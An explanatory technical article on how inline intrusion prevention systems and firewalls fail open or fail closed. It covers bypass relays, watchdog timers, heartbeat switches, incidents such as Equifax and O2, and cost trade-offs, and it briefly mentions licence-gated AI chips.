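# Fail-open bypass in inline security devices and AI chip controls

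## Inline security devices and the two ways they can fail

An inline security device sits in a network link and examines the traffic crossing it. Firewalls are the most familiar kind. Another is the intrusion prevention system (IPS), which drops traffic it identifies as an attack. All traffic on the link must pass through the device, so it can block attacks, but it can also block everything if it breaks. Someone must therefore decide in advance what happens to traffic when the device stops working. The device can either fail open, letting traffic continue without inspection, or fail closed, stopping the traffic.

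The same choice comes up wherever one piece of equipment has to approve the work of another. A web browser needs a rule for when it cannot check whether a site's certificate is still valid. Some policy proposals would have AI chips run only under a licence, and such a chip would need a rule for when the licence server does not respond.

### Inline devices and passive taps

The alternative to an inline device is a passive tap, which receives a copy of the traffic and cannot stop the original. Suppose an attacker on the internet sends a company's web server a packet containing a malicious request.

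If an IPS sits inline, the packet comes in at one of its two network ports and waits in memory. Software puts it together with earlier packets from the same connection and checks whether the result matches descriptions of known attacks or departs from the normal behaviour of the protocol. If it does either, the software discards the packet. Otherwise, the software sends it out of the other port. The web server therefore receives the packet only if the software sends it on.

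With a tap, the original packet goes straight to the web server while a copy goes to a sensor. The sensor can run the same software and find the same attack, but by then the server has the request. Some sensors try to close the connection by sending each end a reset message that appears to come from the other. The message often arrives too late, and it works only for TCP, the protocol behind most web and email traffic.

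The two arrangements also fail differently. If the sensor behind the tap loses power, the company loses its alarms but the web server keeps running. If the inline IPS loses power and traffic has no way around it, the web server becomes unreachable from the internet.

### Fail-open, fail-closed, fail-degraded

Any control, whether it governs traffic, doors or computation, is fail-open if the activity it governs continues unchecked when the control fails. It is fail-closed if the activity stops, and fail-degraded if the activity continues at reduced speed or with fewer functions, as when an overloaded IPS drops low-priority traffic to keep inspecting the rest.

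*Fail Closed, Fail Open, Fail Safe and Failover*, by the network test equipment maker Keysight, gives everyday examples of failing closed and failing open. A courthouse entrance fails closed when its metal detector breaks and visitors have to queue at a second door until a technician repairs it. A hospital fails open when it treats emergency patients before confirming their insurance. The hospital's choice is easy because it can sort out the bill later. The network equivalent that Keysight mentions is to read copies of the uninspected traffic afterward, which is a weaker remedy because it can reveal an intrusion but cannot undo one.

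"Fail-safe" is a word to avoid here, and door locks show why. In that trade a fail-safe lock is one that opens when the power goes, and a fail-secure lock is one that stays locked. iDigHardware (2012), a door-hardware site that has since updated its article for the 2024 building code, explains that electric locks on stairwell doors must release on a fire alarm or a power failure. Someone who meets smoke on the way down can then get back onto another floor. So can a thief, and the site calls this "an obvious security risk". The lock is safe for the people and unsafe for the goods. (A fail-secure lock rarely traps anyone, because the terms describe the outside of the door and most electric locks let people out either way.)

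The term "fail-safe" is ambiguous in computer security too. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, lists two meanings. Under one, a fail-safe system stays secure when it fails, though the failure may damage something. Under the other, it protects data, property and life, though the failure may compromise security. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells the writers of internet standards not to use the term without defining it. The entry *fail safe* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives only the meaning about protecting life and property. Keysight calls a device fail-safe if its failure doesn't disturb neighbouring devices, which in practice means that traffic bypasses it. "Fail-open" and "fail-closed" describe only whether the activity continues after a failure, not who is safe as a result.

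### The kinds of failure

"When the device fails" covers several events that have little in common:

- Power loss: the whole machine goes dark and no software on it can act, so only a part that needs no power can keep the link connected.
- Crash: the inspection software stops while the rest of the machine, including its network ports, still runs.
- Overload: the device works, but more traffic arrives than it can inspect. Its buffers fill, and it must either drop packets or let some through unread.
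- Bad update: new software or new attack descriptions contain a mistake, which can cause a crash or a wave of false alarms on every device that took the update.
- Loss of a remote server: the device is healthy but depends on an answer from elsewhere, such as a licence renewal, and the answer does not come.
- Expired credential: a certificate or licence reaches its end date because nobody renewed it.
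- False alarm: the device works as its makers intended and blocks legitimate traffic that resembles an attack.

A fail-open setting does not help with a false alarm, because the device has not detected a fault. A person has to notice the complaint about blocked traffic and relax the rule. Many products therefore have a simulation mode, which records what the device would have blocked without blocking it, so that administrators can tune the rules before enforcing them.

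Several of the other events can be forced failures, which an adversary causes on purpose to make the device fail open. Overload is the clearest example, since anyone who can send traffic to a device can try to send too much.

One device can have a different setting for each event. On Cisco's Firewall Threat Defense, a program called Snort inspects traffic, and Cisco's *Configure an Inline Set* describes separate fail-open options for when Snort is "busy" (overloaded) and "down" (restarting). By default, the firewall passes traffic without inspection when Snort is down and drops it when Snort is busy. A third setting, hardware bypass, covers loss of power by using a relay or optical switch to connect the two network ports directly. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* says that a software failure that triggers Snort's fail-open option does not trigger the hardware bypass. Whether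 such a firewall "fails open" therefore depends on the event, and its status printout has separate lines for "snort down", "snort busy" and hardware bypass. Forcepoint's *Bypass traffic on overload on Single Engines* shows that a competing product also has a separate checkbox for overload.

A plausible reason for Cisco's split default is that outsiders can cause an overload, whereas a restart usually follows from something the administrator did. Snort restarts when an administrator deploys certain configuration changes, so under the default setting ordinary maintenance briefly interrupts full inspection. While Snort is down, traffic fails open, though the firewall still applies basic access rules based on simple properties of the traffic. Deep inspection and application control stop. Once Snort is running again, it inspects new connections but leaves existing ones alone because it may have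 missed how they began, so a long-lived connection can escape inspection well after the device has recovered.

Expired credentials have caused both outcomes on a large scale. A digital certificate is a document used to verify a machine's identity until a fixed date. In December 2018, one expired in software that the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson supplied to the British mobile operator O2, and the service stopped. *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (Daffron and Quantrill, 2018) reports that the outage lasted nearly 24 hours and affected 25 million customers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says it began at 4:30 am on 6 December and affected services including data on O2's 2G, 3G and 4G networks.

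At Equifax, an American credit bureau, a certificate expired on a device that decrypted traffic so that the company's intrusion detection and prevention systems could inspect it. The device's default setting let traffic through still encrypted, so business ran as usual but the inspection systems could not analyse the traffic. Fortune (2018), reporting on an investigation by Congress's audit agency, wrote that attackers made 9,000 queries and went undetected for 76 days. It also said that inspection had not worked for 10 months. The House Oversight Committee put the figure at 19 months, and found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

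### The arithmetic of availability

Network engineers measure the cost of a fail-closed device as lost availability, the share of time for which a component works:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF (mean time between failures) is the average running time from one failure to the next. MTTR (mean time to repair) is the average time from a failure until the component works again. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends the formula for estimating the availability of a component whose maker publishes no figure.

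An IPS that runs for an average of 50,000 hours between failures and takes 8 hours to repair has an availability of 50,000 / 50,008, or about 99.984%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the missing 0.016% comes to an average of about 1.4 hours of downtime a year. Failures come about 5.7 years apart, so the company will typically go several years without an outage and then lose a whole working day. Repair time matters as much as reliability. Cutting the repair from 8 hours to 1 reduces average downtime to about 10 minutes a year, the same gain as buying a device that fails one-eighth as often.

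When devices are in series, the link works only if all of them do, so its availability is the product of theirs. QNX's *Series calculations* gives the example of two modules, each available 99.999% of the time, whose combined availability is 99.998%. Adding the second module doubles the downtime, from a little over five minutes a year to more than ten. Three of the IPS-like devices above in series have an availability of 0.99984 × 0.99984 × 0.99984, or about 99.952%, which raises the expected outage to 4.2 hours a year. Each security product that a company adds makes the link slightly less dependable if the product fails closed. The calculation also assumes that the devices fail independently, which isn't true if a bad update reaches all of them in the same hour.

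Fail-open equipment takes the device almost entirely out of the availability product. If the IPS fails and traffic flows around it, the link stays up, and the 1.4 hours become hours without inspection instead of hours without service. There is little reason to expect the figure to stay at 1.4, though, because repair cannot start until someone notices the failure. Users report a network outage within minutes, but they have no cause to complain when only inspection stops. Replacing the 8-hour repair time in the formula with the House committee's 19 months, roughly 13,900 hours, lowers the share of time for which inspection works from 99.984% to about 78%.

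### The case for denial

The argument that silent failures are the dangerous ones is half a century old. In a 1975 paper, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers, including "fail-safe defaults". (Here "safe" means locked, whereas on a stairwell door it means unlocked.) The principle, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that nobody has access unless a rule grants it.

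They reason that people make mistakes when they design and build large systems, and that some cases will always get too little thought. If a mechanism works by granting permission, a mistake tends to refuse someone who should have had access, and that person's complaint quickly brings it to light. If it works by listing what to exclude, a mistake tends to admit someone who should have been kept out, and nobody may ever notice in normal use. Equifax's expired certificate closely fits the second case. O2's fits the first, since the fault did enormous harm for a day but no one could have overlooked it.

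An IPS fits poorly with the principle even when it is working correctly. It works by exclusion, blocking traffic that matches its attack rules and letting everything else through, so an attack that matches no rule passes undetected. An IPS set to fail open also lets traffic through when it breaks down.

Official guidance still favors blocking traffic when a device fails. myctrl.tools' *SC-7(18) Fail Secure* reproduces an entry from the US government's catalogue of security controls, which requires that the failure of a device at a network's boundary not let outside information in. Cisco's default, by contrast, lets traffic through while a Snort process restarts.

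That does not make the fail-open default a mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about errors in design and implementation, so applying their argument to power cuts and overloads requires a further step. They also set reliability aside, so their case for denying access by default barely considers the harm from interrupted service. And they presented their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, which may find that the problem does not matter. A company might well conclude that an hour without inspection would do less harm than an hour without a network.

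In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder write that mechanisms that prevent mistakes are useful but have little value as protection if someone can bypass them deliberately. A fail-open control may be adequate against accidents, which are no more likely to happen when the control is down, but an adversary can wait for it to fail or make it fail.

The two kinds of failure also harm different people. When O2's network stopped, its customers lost their connection that morning and the company heard about it at once. When inspection lapsed at Equifax, the company's service kept running. Much of the harm fell on people whose names, birth dates and Social Security numbers the attackers took, and who had no say in how the device was set. The choice of failure mode therefore depends on who is harmed in each case as well as on the odds of a breakdown.

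## How bypass hardware keeps traffic flowing around a failed intrusion prevention system

An IPS without power cannot forward packets, so an operator who wants traffic to continue after a failure needs bypass hardware. Some manufacturers build the IPS with a pair of ports that connect directly to each other when it loses power. Others sell a bypass switch, a separate box that sits in the link and routes traffic around an IPS that has stopped responding.

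### The relay inside the IPS

The built-in version uses a relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet. While the machine runs, current through the electromagnet holds the relay's contacts in a position that connects both network ports to the machine's electronics. When the current stops, a spring moves the contacts back to a position that connects the two ports to each other. This needs no software, so it works even when the machine has no power. A diagram in the *IB831 User Manual* for an IBASE computer board with bypass ports shows the relays with current in the normal state and without it in the bypass state.

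A malicious request that arrives during bypass crosses the relay's contacts as an electrical signal and reaches the web server uninspected. Engineers call the relay "closed" in this position because it completes a circuit, so a device that has failed open has a closed relay. Citrix's *Ethernet Bypass* uses "closed" in this sense.

The bypass circuit connects two specific ports, so operators cannot choose which ports to pair. In Cisco's *Hardware Bypass Network Modules*, port 1 pairs only with port 2, and port 3 only with port 4.

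Fibre ports need an optical switch for bypass because metal contacts cannot conduct light. The switch redirects light from one cable into the other without amplifying it. In normal operation the IPS receives a signal and sends out a fresh one, but in bypass a single signal has to travel through both cables and the switch. Silicom's *PE310G4BPI9 Bypass Card* (2018), the data sheet of a fibre card for inline devices, gives a typical loss of 0.99 decibels for the short-range version, or about a fifth of the light, and a maximum of 1.9 decibels, a little over a third. Silicom also halves the permitted cable length, to 5 kilometres for the long-range version. A link that exceeds this limit may work in normal operation and fail only in bypass.

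### Hung software and the watchdog timer

If the software crashes while the power is on, the relay stays in the inspection position, and traffic keeps going into a machine that no longer forwards it. Manufacturers handle this with a watchdog timer, a countdown that working software keeps restarting. If the software hangs, the countdown reaches zero and a small separate controller switches the ports to bypass.

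On the Silicom card, a programmer sets the length of the countdown by choosing a whole number n from 0 to 15:

interval = 2ⁿ × 0.1 seconds

The shortest interval is a tenth of a second, n = 5 gives 3.2 seconds, and n = 15 gives 3,276.8 seconds, or nearly 55 minutes. A very short interval risks switching off inspection whenever the software pauses briefly, while a long one keeps the link down for longer after a crash.

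Firewalls from the French company Stormshield activate the bypass when a countdown of one to four minutes runs out. According to Stormshield's *Managing Bypass on SNS Firewalls* (2025), a component called the hardware manager restarts the countdown. The countdown runs out if the operating system stops responding or is overloaded, so severe overload can trigger the bypass even without a crash.

A watchdog detects failures only in the software it monitors. Citrix states that any hardware or software failure closes the relay, but adds that the relay does not respond when the appliance's accelerators, the programs that speed up traffic, stop working. An operator who read only the first statement would wrongly expect the relay to close when the accelerators fail.

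### The interruption during switching

Bypass shortens an outage but doesn't eliminate it. The Stormshield mechanism takes about 100 milliseconds to switch, but the devices at either end of the link generally need another 3 to 10 seconds to detect that the connection has changed. Traffic therefore resumes roughly 3 to 10 seconds after a power cut. After a software hang, the watchdog's countdown must also run out before the mechanism switches, so the outage lasts from about 63 seconds to 4 minutes 10 seconds.

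The neighbouring devices account for most of the delay after the relay moves. ManualsLib's *Hardware Bypass Network Modules*, a copy of a hardware guide for another security appliance, lists several causes. The device at the far end of a fibre may wait a set time before registering a link change. Network switches may run the spanning tree protocol, which checks that a new connection has not created a loop, and routers may have to recalculate their paths. Cisco recommends the PortFast setting on neighbouring switches that run spanning tree, because it can reduce the delay. Users may lose connections during the interruption and again when the bypassed device returns to normal operation.

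After a power failure, the relay must also stay in bypass until the inspection software has loaded. If it switched back as soon as power returned, it would send traffic into a machine that could not yet forward it. On the Citrix appliance, the relay stays closed until the appliance has fully initialised. The Silicom card powers up in bypass mode by default, and software can switch it to normal mode only after the card's driver has loaded.

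Trend Micro's *Zero Power High Availability Installation Guide* (2018) shows what can happen without such a delay. It describes an external relay box for the company's TippingPoint IPSs. The box draws all its power from the IPS through a special USB cable. If the IPS loses power, so does the box, and its relays send traffic around the IPS. During a full reboot, however, the cable still powers the box, so the relays keep sending traffic to the IPS, which blocks it all until it has finished starting up. Trend Micro therefore instructs operators to unplug the cable before a planned reboot and plug it back in afterwards.

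### The external bypass switch

A bypass switch tests the IPS by sending packets through it. For each link, the switch has four ports. Two network ports connect to the devices on either side, and two monitor ports connect to the IPS. In normal operation, traffic enters at one network port, goes out through a monitor port to the IPS, comes back through the other monitor port and continues along the link. Net Optics' *iBypass HD User Manual* describes how the switch handles a failure:

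1. The switch sends a heartbeat packet, a small test packet, out of monitor port 1 at a fixed interval. If the IPS is forwarding traffic, the packet arrives at monitor port 2.
2. The IPS fails, and a heartbeat packet does not arrive in time. The switch records a miss. Ordinary traffic is still going to the IPS and getting no further.
3. More heartbeats go missing, until the number of consecutive misses reaches a limit that the operator has set. The manual's example uses three.
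4. The switch sends traffic directly from one network port to the other, without inspection. It continues to send heartbeats to the IPS.
5. The IPS recovers, and a heartbeat arrives at monitor port 2.
6. The switch sends traffic through the IPS again.

An operator can also start the bypass by command, for example to take the IPS out for maintenance. During bypass, the switch acts as a passive tap and copies traffic to the IPS. Net Optics suggests using this mode to observe normal traffic before putting a new IPS inline.

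The time that passes between the failure and the bypass depends on three settings: the interval between heartbeats (I), the time allowed for one to return (T), and the number of consecutive misses required (n). In the quickest case, the IPS fails just before a heartbeat is due. The switch sends that heartbeat at once and the nth one (n − 1) intervals later, then waits for the timeout:

shortest detection time = (n − 1) × I + T

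In the slowest case, the IPS fails just after a heartbeat has passed through, so almost a full interval goes by before the first miss can begin:

longest detection time = n × I + T

Net Optics sets both the interval and the timeout to 1,000 milliseconds by default. At these settings, detection takes 1 to 2 seconds with the default limit of one miss, 3 to 4 seconds with a limit of three, and 10 to 11 seconds with the maximum limit of ten. Even the longest of these times is much shorter than the one-minute minimum of Stormshield's watchdog.

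Other makers allow faster tests. Gigamon's *About Heartbeat Profiles* gives a minimum interval of 30 milliseconds, a timeout of 20 milliseconds and a retry count of zero. If zero retries means that one missed heartbeat counts as a failure, the formulas give a detection time of 20 to 50 milliseconds. The same retry count can mean different things on different products, since the Net Optics switch uses a count of 1 for a single miss. Gigamon's defaults are an interval of 1,000 milliseconds, a timeout of 500 milliseconds and three retries. If this means one failed attempt and three more, detection takes between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds.

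Faster failure detection makes false alarms more likely, because a busy IPS may lose a heartbeat while it is still inspecting traffic. If the limit is one missed heartbeat, that loss switches inspection off. The type of test packet can also cause false alarms. Gigamon's standard heartbeat is an ARP packet, which computers use to find each other's hardware addresses on a local network. An IPS configured to pass only IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, may drop it. The switch would then treat a healthy IPS as failed, so Gigamon lets operators supply their own test packet.

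Operators also have to decide how much evidence of recovery to require before sending traffic back to the IPS. The Net Optics switch returns traffic after one successful heartbeat, so an IPS that keeps crashing and restarting could repeatedly regain and lose the traffic, with an interruption each time it fails. Gigamon's default profile includes a 30-second recovery period. Niagara Networks' *Dual-Protection Bypass* describes a switch that lets the operator choose how many heartbeats must arrive before traffic returns to the IPS. If the Niagara switch loses the physical signal from the IPS, it starts the bypass immediately, without counting missed heartbeats.

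The heartbeat system needs power, so a bypass switch also needs a way to pass traffic when its own power fails. In Niagara's switch, the electronics redirect traffic when heartbeats stop. If the switch loses power, an optical relay joins the two network ports, as in a built-in bypass, and they stay joined after power returns until heartbeats come through again. Gigamon's *Logical Bypass and Physical Bypass* makes the same distinction. Logical bypass works on ordinary ports, while physical bypass, which covers failure of the Gigamon device, needs special hardware.

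### Hardware bypass and Snort Fail Open

On Cisco's firewalls, hardware bypass and Snort Fail Open respond to different faults. Snort is one of several programs on the firewall. If only Snort stops, the others can still carry packets from one port to the other, and the Snort Fail Open setting determines whether they do. Hardware bypass connects the ports without using any of the firewall's software.

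Cisco's *Configure Secure Firewall 3100 FDM 7.7.0 Hardware Bypass* lists what can trigger hardware bypass: a crash or reboot of the application; a crash, reboot or upgrade of the whole device; a loss of power; or a manual command. "Application" presumably means the firewall software as a whole, which includes Snort.

| Event | Setting that applies | Traffic if the setting is on | Traffic if it is off |
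|---|---|---|---|
| Snort has more traffic than it can inspect | Snort Fail Open, "busy" | Passes without inspection | Stops |
| Snort stops or restarts | Snort Fail Open, "down" | Passes without inspection | Stops |
| The firewall application crashes | Hardware bypass | Passes from port to port | Stops |
| The firewall loses power | Hardware bypass | Passes from port to port | Stops |

One of Cisco's sample status printouts shows hardware bypass on standby and both Snort options off. A firewall with those settings lets all traffic through uninspected during a power cut but drops all traffic when Snort crashes. The opposite settings would reverse both outcomes. Pulling the firewall's power cable therefore doesn't test how it would handle a Snort crash.

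Software bypass can also delay traffic. Cisco's *Snort restart traffic behavior* warns that even with the "down" option on, some packets can sit in a buffer for several seconds before the firewall recognises that Snort has stopped, though they do eventually pass.

After an upgrade, the two settings may not be what an administrator expects. Release 7.7.0 added hardware bypass to 3100 firewalls managed through Cisco's on-device software. A firewall upgraded from an earlier release keeps its pairs of inline ports, but with hardware bypass disabled. Hardware bypass also requires a particular kind of network module, and a firewall without one has only the software version. Cisco describes hardware bypass as useful on ports where the firewall only monitors or logs traffic. The firewall doesn't block traffic on those ports even when it is working, so the company loses some records during a bypass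 but no protection.

### Setting the same equipment to block

Bypass equipment can also be set to fail closed. On the Net Optics switch, the operator can change the fail_state setting from "fail-to-wire" to "no_traffic". According to the manual, the switch then responds to the same missed heartbeats by blocking the link.

The *EdgeLens Focus User Guide* (2022) from Garland Technology, another maker of bypass switches, treats a failure of the switch separately from a failure of the IPS. The "fail mode" setting, open or closed, determines what happens when the switch loses power. A second option, "reverse bypass", makes the switch stop transmitting on both network ports when the IPS and its backup have both failed, so the devices at either end detect a dead link. An operator could let traffic through in a power cut but stop it when the switch has power and no working IPS is available. Garland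 Technology's *EdgeSafe Bypass User Guide* (2021) describes a similar choice for a different product. When heartbeats stop, that switch can bypass the IPS, act as a tap or drop the link.

Dropping the link, rather than accepting traffic and discarding it, lets routers detect the failure and switch to a second path if the network has one. The Silicom card has a "disconnect" mode that simulates an unplugged cable, and an operator can choose it instead of bypass for a power failure or a software hang. The operator can also disable bypass permanently, so that the card behaves like an ordinary network card even after a power cut.

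Stormshield ships its firewalls in what it calls Security mode, in which the bypass never operates, even during a critical failure. An administrator who wants traffic to continue has to turn on Safety mode. (The safety in question is that of the service.)

Some customers are not allowed to let traffic bypass a failed device uninspected. STIG Viewer's *The IDPS must fail securely in the event of an operational failure* (2017) reproduces a US Defense Department requirement for intrusion detection and prevention systems. If monitoring and detection fail, the device must either stop forwarding traffic or continue to apply its security policies. According to STIG Viewer's *The TPS must fail to a secure state which maintains access control* (2022), the department's guide to TippingPoint devices requires inspectors to record a fault if any of the device's built-in high-availability settings is "Permit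 All". The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, is less strict, and version 1.0 of its IPS module lists "Fail Secure" among the strictly optional requirements.

### Faults that a heartbeat misses

Bypass restores the connection but leaves inspection off. Trend Micro's installation guide warns that nothing inspects or blocks traffic while the relay box bypasses the IPS. Users are unlikely to report the lapse, so administrators have to look for signs such as Stormshield's log entry that the timer expired, or the lights going out on the bypassed ports.

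The return to inspection is also disruptive. Manually resetting a Stormshield firewall breaks connections that began during the bypass, and the computers at each end have to set them up again. This delays users, but it avoids the inspection gap that Snort leaves for long-lived connections when it restarts.

A more serious limitation is that an ordinary heartbeat tests whether the IPS forwards packets, which an IPS can do without inspecting them. Suppose a company puts a Cisco firewall behind a bypass switch and turns on Snort Fail Open. If Snort crashes, the firewall passes all traffic, including heartbeats, so the switch records the IPS as healthy. Because the firewall itself fails open, the switch can't detect the crash. A heartbeat would also have missed the failure at Equifax, where the device with the expired certificate kept forwarding traffic for months.

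Gigamon partly addresses this problem with a negative heartbeat. The switch sends a packet that a working IPS should drop, and marks the IPS as failed if the packet comes out the other side. An operator can run negative and ordinary heartbeats together, and the IPS then has to pass both. The negative heartbeat would catch the Snort failure, provided that Snort blocks the test packet and the firewall's simpler rules do not. It would not catch an IPS that still recognises the test packet but has lost the rest of its attack descriptions. The operator also has to supply the test packet, because there is no standard one for the negative heartbeat.

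If the switch responds to a failed negative heartbeat by bypassing the IPS, traffic continues uninspected, as it did before the fault was detected. The company gains an alarm, which may be very useful if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for 19 months, but it gains protection only if the switch blocks traffic or sends it to another IPS.

Garland's switch can send heartbeats both ways through the IPS, and the operator decides what counts as a failure. Under the "bidirectional" rule, the switch reacts only if heartbeats fail in both directions, so it would keep sending traffic through an IPS that forwards outgoing traffic but loses everything incoming. Under the "unidirectional" rule, it reacts to a loss in either direction. Gigamon always treats a failure in one direction as a failure in both.

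### The switch as a single point of failure

Once the company installs a bypass switch, all traffic depends on the switch instead of the IPS. Niagara writes that its combination of electronics and optical relay has "no single point of failure", and Net Optics makes a similar claim for its links. The relay supports this claim when the switch loses power. It offers less protection when the switch has power but its electronics have hung or an administrator has misconfigured it. A broken relay or port would stop traffic whatever the state of the IPS.

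The exchange can still be worthwhile because a bypass switch does a simpler job than an IPS and should fail less often. Silicom predicts a mean time between failures of 33 years for its bypass card, based on an industry reliability standard. With the 8-hour repair time used earlier for an IPS, a switch that matched this figure would be down for about 15 minutes a year on average, compared with 1.4 hours for an IPS that fails every 50,000 hours.

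### A second IPS

A company that wants both service and inspection to survive a failure can install a second IPS. The Defense Department's 2017 requirement calls for redundant devices rather than a policy of failing open. McAfee acknowledged in its deployment guide for Network Security Platform 6.0 that an inline sensor becomes a single point of failure, and recommended deploying two.

In theory, adding a second IPS greatly reduces downtime. If each IPS is available 99.984% of the time and the two fail independently, both are down at once for an average of less than a second a year (0.00016 × 0.00016 of the time), which is less time than it takes to switch from one to the other.

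A backup IPS has to receive traffic when the primary fails. In the Net Optics high-availability mode, two bypass switches work as a pair, each with its own IPS attached. If heartbeats through the primary IPS stop, the pair sends traffic through the backup. Garland's EdgeLens switch also sends traffic to a backup IPS before bypassing inspection. Operators can set it to return to the primary automatically once the primary recovers.

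Many devices with built-in bypass cannot use it when paired with a backup device. Cisco does not support hardware bypass on the 3100 firewalls in high-availability mode, Stormshield calls the two functions incompatible, and Citrix disables its relay in that mode. This is probably because the two mechanisms would conflict. If the main firewall lost power and its relay connected the ports, packets could pass through the failed firewall uninspected even though a working backup could inspect them. A company that uses these products has to decide in advance whether traffic should bypass inspection or move to the backup when a device fails. An external switch can send traffic to the backup first and bypass inspection only if the backup also fails.

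A standby firewall adds costs beyond the price of the second machine. Cisco's *License requirements for Firewall Threat Defense device high availability* requires two licence entitlements, one for each firewall, even though the standby unit usually inspects no traffic. Under Cisco's *Hardware requirements*, both units must be the same model with the same interfaces, modules and memory, so a company cannot use an older firewall as the spare. Bypass hardware also costs money, and the reseller Connection lists a single Cisco fibre module with bypass at $13,610.75.

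A pair of IPSs also has to share data about current connections, because a backup that takes over partway through a connection has not inspected the earlier packets. McAfee advertised "stateful" failover, in which the backup already has this data. In a post on Cisco's support forum, htarra (2009) warned that Cisco's IPS appliances did not support stateful failover and might drop traffic whose outgoing and incoming packets took different paths. Such split paths are common in networks with redundant routers, so adding equipment for reliability could cause an IPS to block legitimate connections.

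The figure of less than a second a year also depends on the two devices failing independently. Separate power supplies make that assumption fairly reasonable for power faults, but it is much less reasonable for software, because two identical firewalls running the same version and rules are likely to crash on the same packet or bad update. If both crash, the operator again has to choose between an open link and a closed one.

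## Why a company sets its intrusion prevention system to fail open

For a company with one internet link, one IPS on it and no backup, the choice of failure mode depends on whether an hour without a network is worse than an hour without inspection. The figures below are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The cost of each setting

An outage costs the company $100,000 an hour in lost sales and idle staff. The IPS is out of action for 4 hours a year. (The earlier figure of 1.4 hours covered only breakdowns that need a repair. This one adds crashes, restarts and updates.) If the IPS fails closed, the annual cost is

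4 hours × $100,000 = $400,000

The cost of failing open depends on what the IPS prevents. The company also has a firewall and antivirus software, so only the attacks that those would miss count here. Suppose the IPS alone stops one intrusion every two years, and each would have cost $2 million. The IPS then saves $1 million a year, or about $114 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. If it fails at random moments that have nothing to do with attacks, failing open costs

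4 hours × $114 ≈ $460

Failing closed costs nearly 900 times as much as failing open. Even if an intrusion cost $20 million instead of $2 million, failing open would cost only about $4,600 a year.

Failing open is cheap only if the failure sets off an alarm and someone responds to it. At $114 an hour, an unnoticed lapse in inspection costs as much as a year of failing closed after about 3,500 hours, or 146 days. A 19-month lapse, like the one at Equifax, would cost this company about $1.6 million on average.

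### An attacker who can use the gap

The $460 figure also holds only if attackers do nothing to find or create a lapse. An automated attack that retries every few minutes will run into any lapse that lasts an hour. Other attackers force a failure. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes attackers who send huge volumes of traffic, or oddly fragmented packets, to exhaust or crash a sensor. Another technique, blinding, uses decoy traffic to trigger a flood of alerts while the real attack runs, so that either the sensor fails or the staff overlook the alert for that attack.

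Let p be the chance that, in a given year, an attacker gets in through a lapse and causes the $2 million loss. Failing open then costs p × $2 million a year, and the two settings break even when

p × $2 million = $400,000, so p = 20%

Below 20%, failing open is cheaper. Above it, failing closed is. With C for the hourly cost of an outage, H for the hours of failure a year and L for the loss from an intrusion, the general formula is

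break-even p = C × H / L

The answer varies widely with the kind of company:

| Case | C | H | L | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company above | $100,000 | 4 | $2 million | 20% |
| The same company with a backup IPS | $100,000 | 0.4 | $2 million | 2% |
| A small office | $5,000 | 4 | $2 million | 1% |
| A holder of sensitive records | $100,000 | 4 | $20 million | 2% |
| A factory that stops without its link | $1 million | 4 | $2 million | 200% |

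A break-even point of 200% means that the factory should fail open however capable the attacker is, since p cannot exceed 100%.

For the company in the first row, 20% is a high threshold. Intrusions that only the IPS would stop occur once every two years, so two in five of them would have to coincide with a lapse to reach it. By chance, about one in 2,200 would. But attackers who retry constantly or can crash the device at will could easily reach two in five. The company therefore has to estimate p from how easily an outsider could cause each kind of failure. Cisco's separate defaults for restarts and overload fit this approach.

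Forced failures also make failing closed more expensive. An attacker who can crash a fail-closed IPS can cut off the company's internet access, and a 20-hour outage would cost the company $2 million, as much as the intrusion. A fail-closed IPS would be more useful than a fail-open one to an extortionist who wants to stop the business.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far the company has paid for both outages and intrusions. Often it pays for only part of an intrusion, because the stolen data belongs to other people. If the company bears a share s of the $2 million, failing open costs it p × s × $2 million, and its break-even point becomes

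p = 20% / s

If the company bears half the loss, it sets the system to fail closed only when p is above 40%. If it bears a fifth, the break-even point is 100%, so it never has a financial reason to choose fail closed. If others bear the whole loss, failing open costs the company nothing while failing closed still costs it $400,000, so it chooses fail open whatever p is.

That choice can be very bad for society as a whole. At p = 40%, failing open causes an expected loss of $800,000 a year, twice the cost of failing closed. The company calculates its own costs correctly but leaves out the cost to others.

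Fines and lawsuits can shift some of the cost of an intrusion back to the company. At p = 40%, failing closed would be worthwhile only if the company expected to pay $1 million for each intrusion. If only half of such intrusions are discovered, the penalty for each discovered one must be $2 million. A regulator can avoid this calculation by mandating a failure mode, but then it has to know what an outage would cost.

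Outages also hurt people outside the company, as O2's customers found, but those customers knew which company to blame. A victim of identity theft may never learn where the thief got the data.

### Blame and maintenance

The people inside the company who choose the setting face a similar mismatch. According to NSS Labs, a firm that tested security products, security operations teams manage the IPS at about 62% of companies, and network operations teams at 21%. The security team has to explain why its product stopped everyone's work if a fail-closed IPS breaks, but it may have nothing to explain if a fail-open one does.

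If p is 25%, a little above the break-even point, failing open costs an average of $500,000 a year, compared with $400,000 for failing closed. But in three years out of four, no one exploits the gap, and the team appears to have saved the company $400,000. The chance of three such years in a row is 42%, so a manager who stays in the job for three years could easily make the more expensive choice and leave with a good record.

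Availability pressure is the push to keep a service running, which leads operators, vendors and lawmakers to weaken or bypass a control that could stop it. It affects vendors because a buyer who fears outages may not put the product inline. Vendors address that fear by adding bypass ports, which keep traffic flowing if the device fails.

Maintenance is another reason to fail open. Telnet Networks' *Deploying Inline Intrusion Prevention Systems (IPS) with Bypass Switches* (2014), a reseller's article, lists scheduled and unscheduled maintenance, power loss and overload as events that break the link. If an IPS needs a ten-minute restart every month, maintenance alone accounts for 2 of the 4 hours in the example and costs a fail-closed company $200,000 a year. Its staff would have good reason to postpone updates, and an IPS with old attack descriptions misses new attacks. Failing open during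 a short restart may therefore improve inspection over the rest of the year. The company can also restart the device at night, when an outage would cost less, though a patient attacker could learn a regular schedule and time an attack to match.

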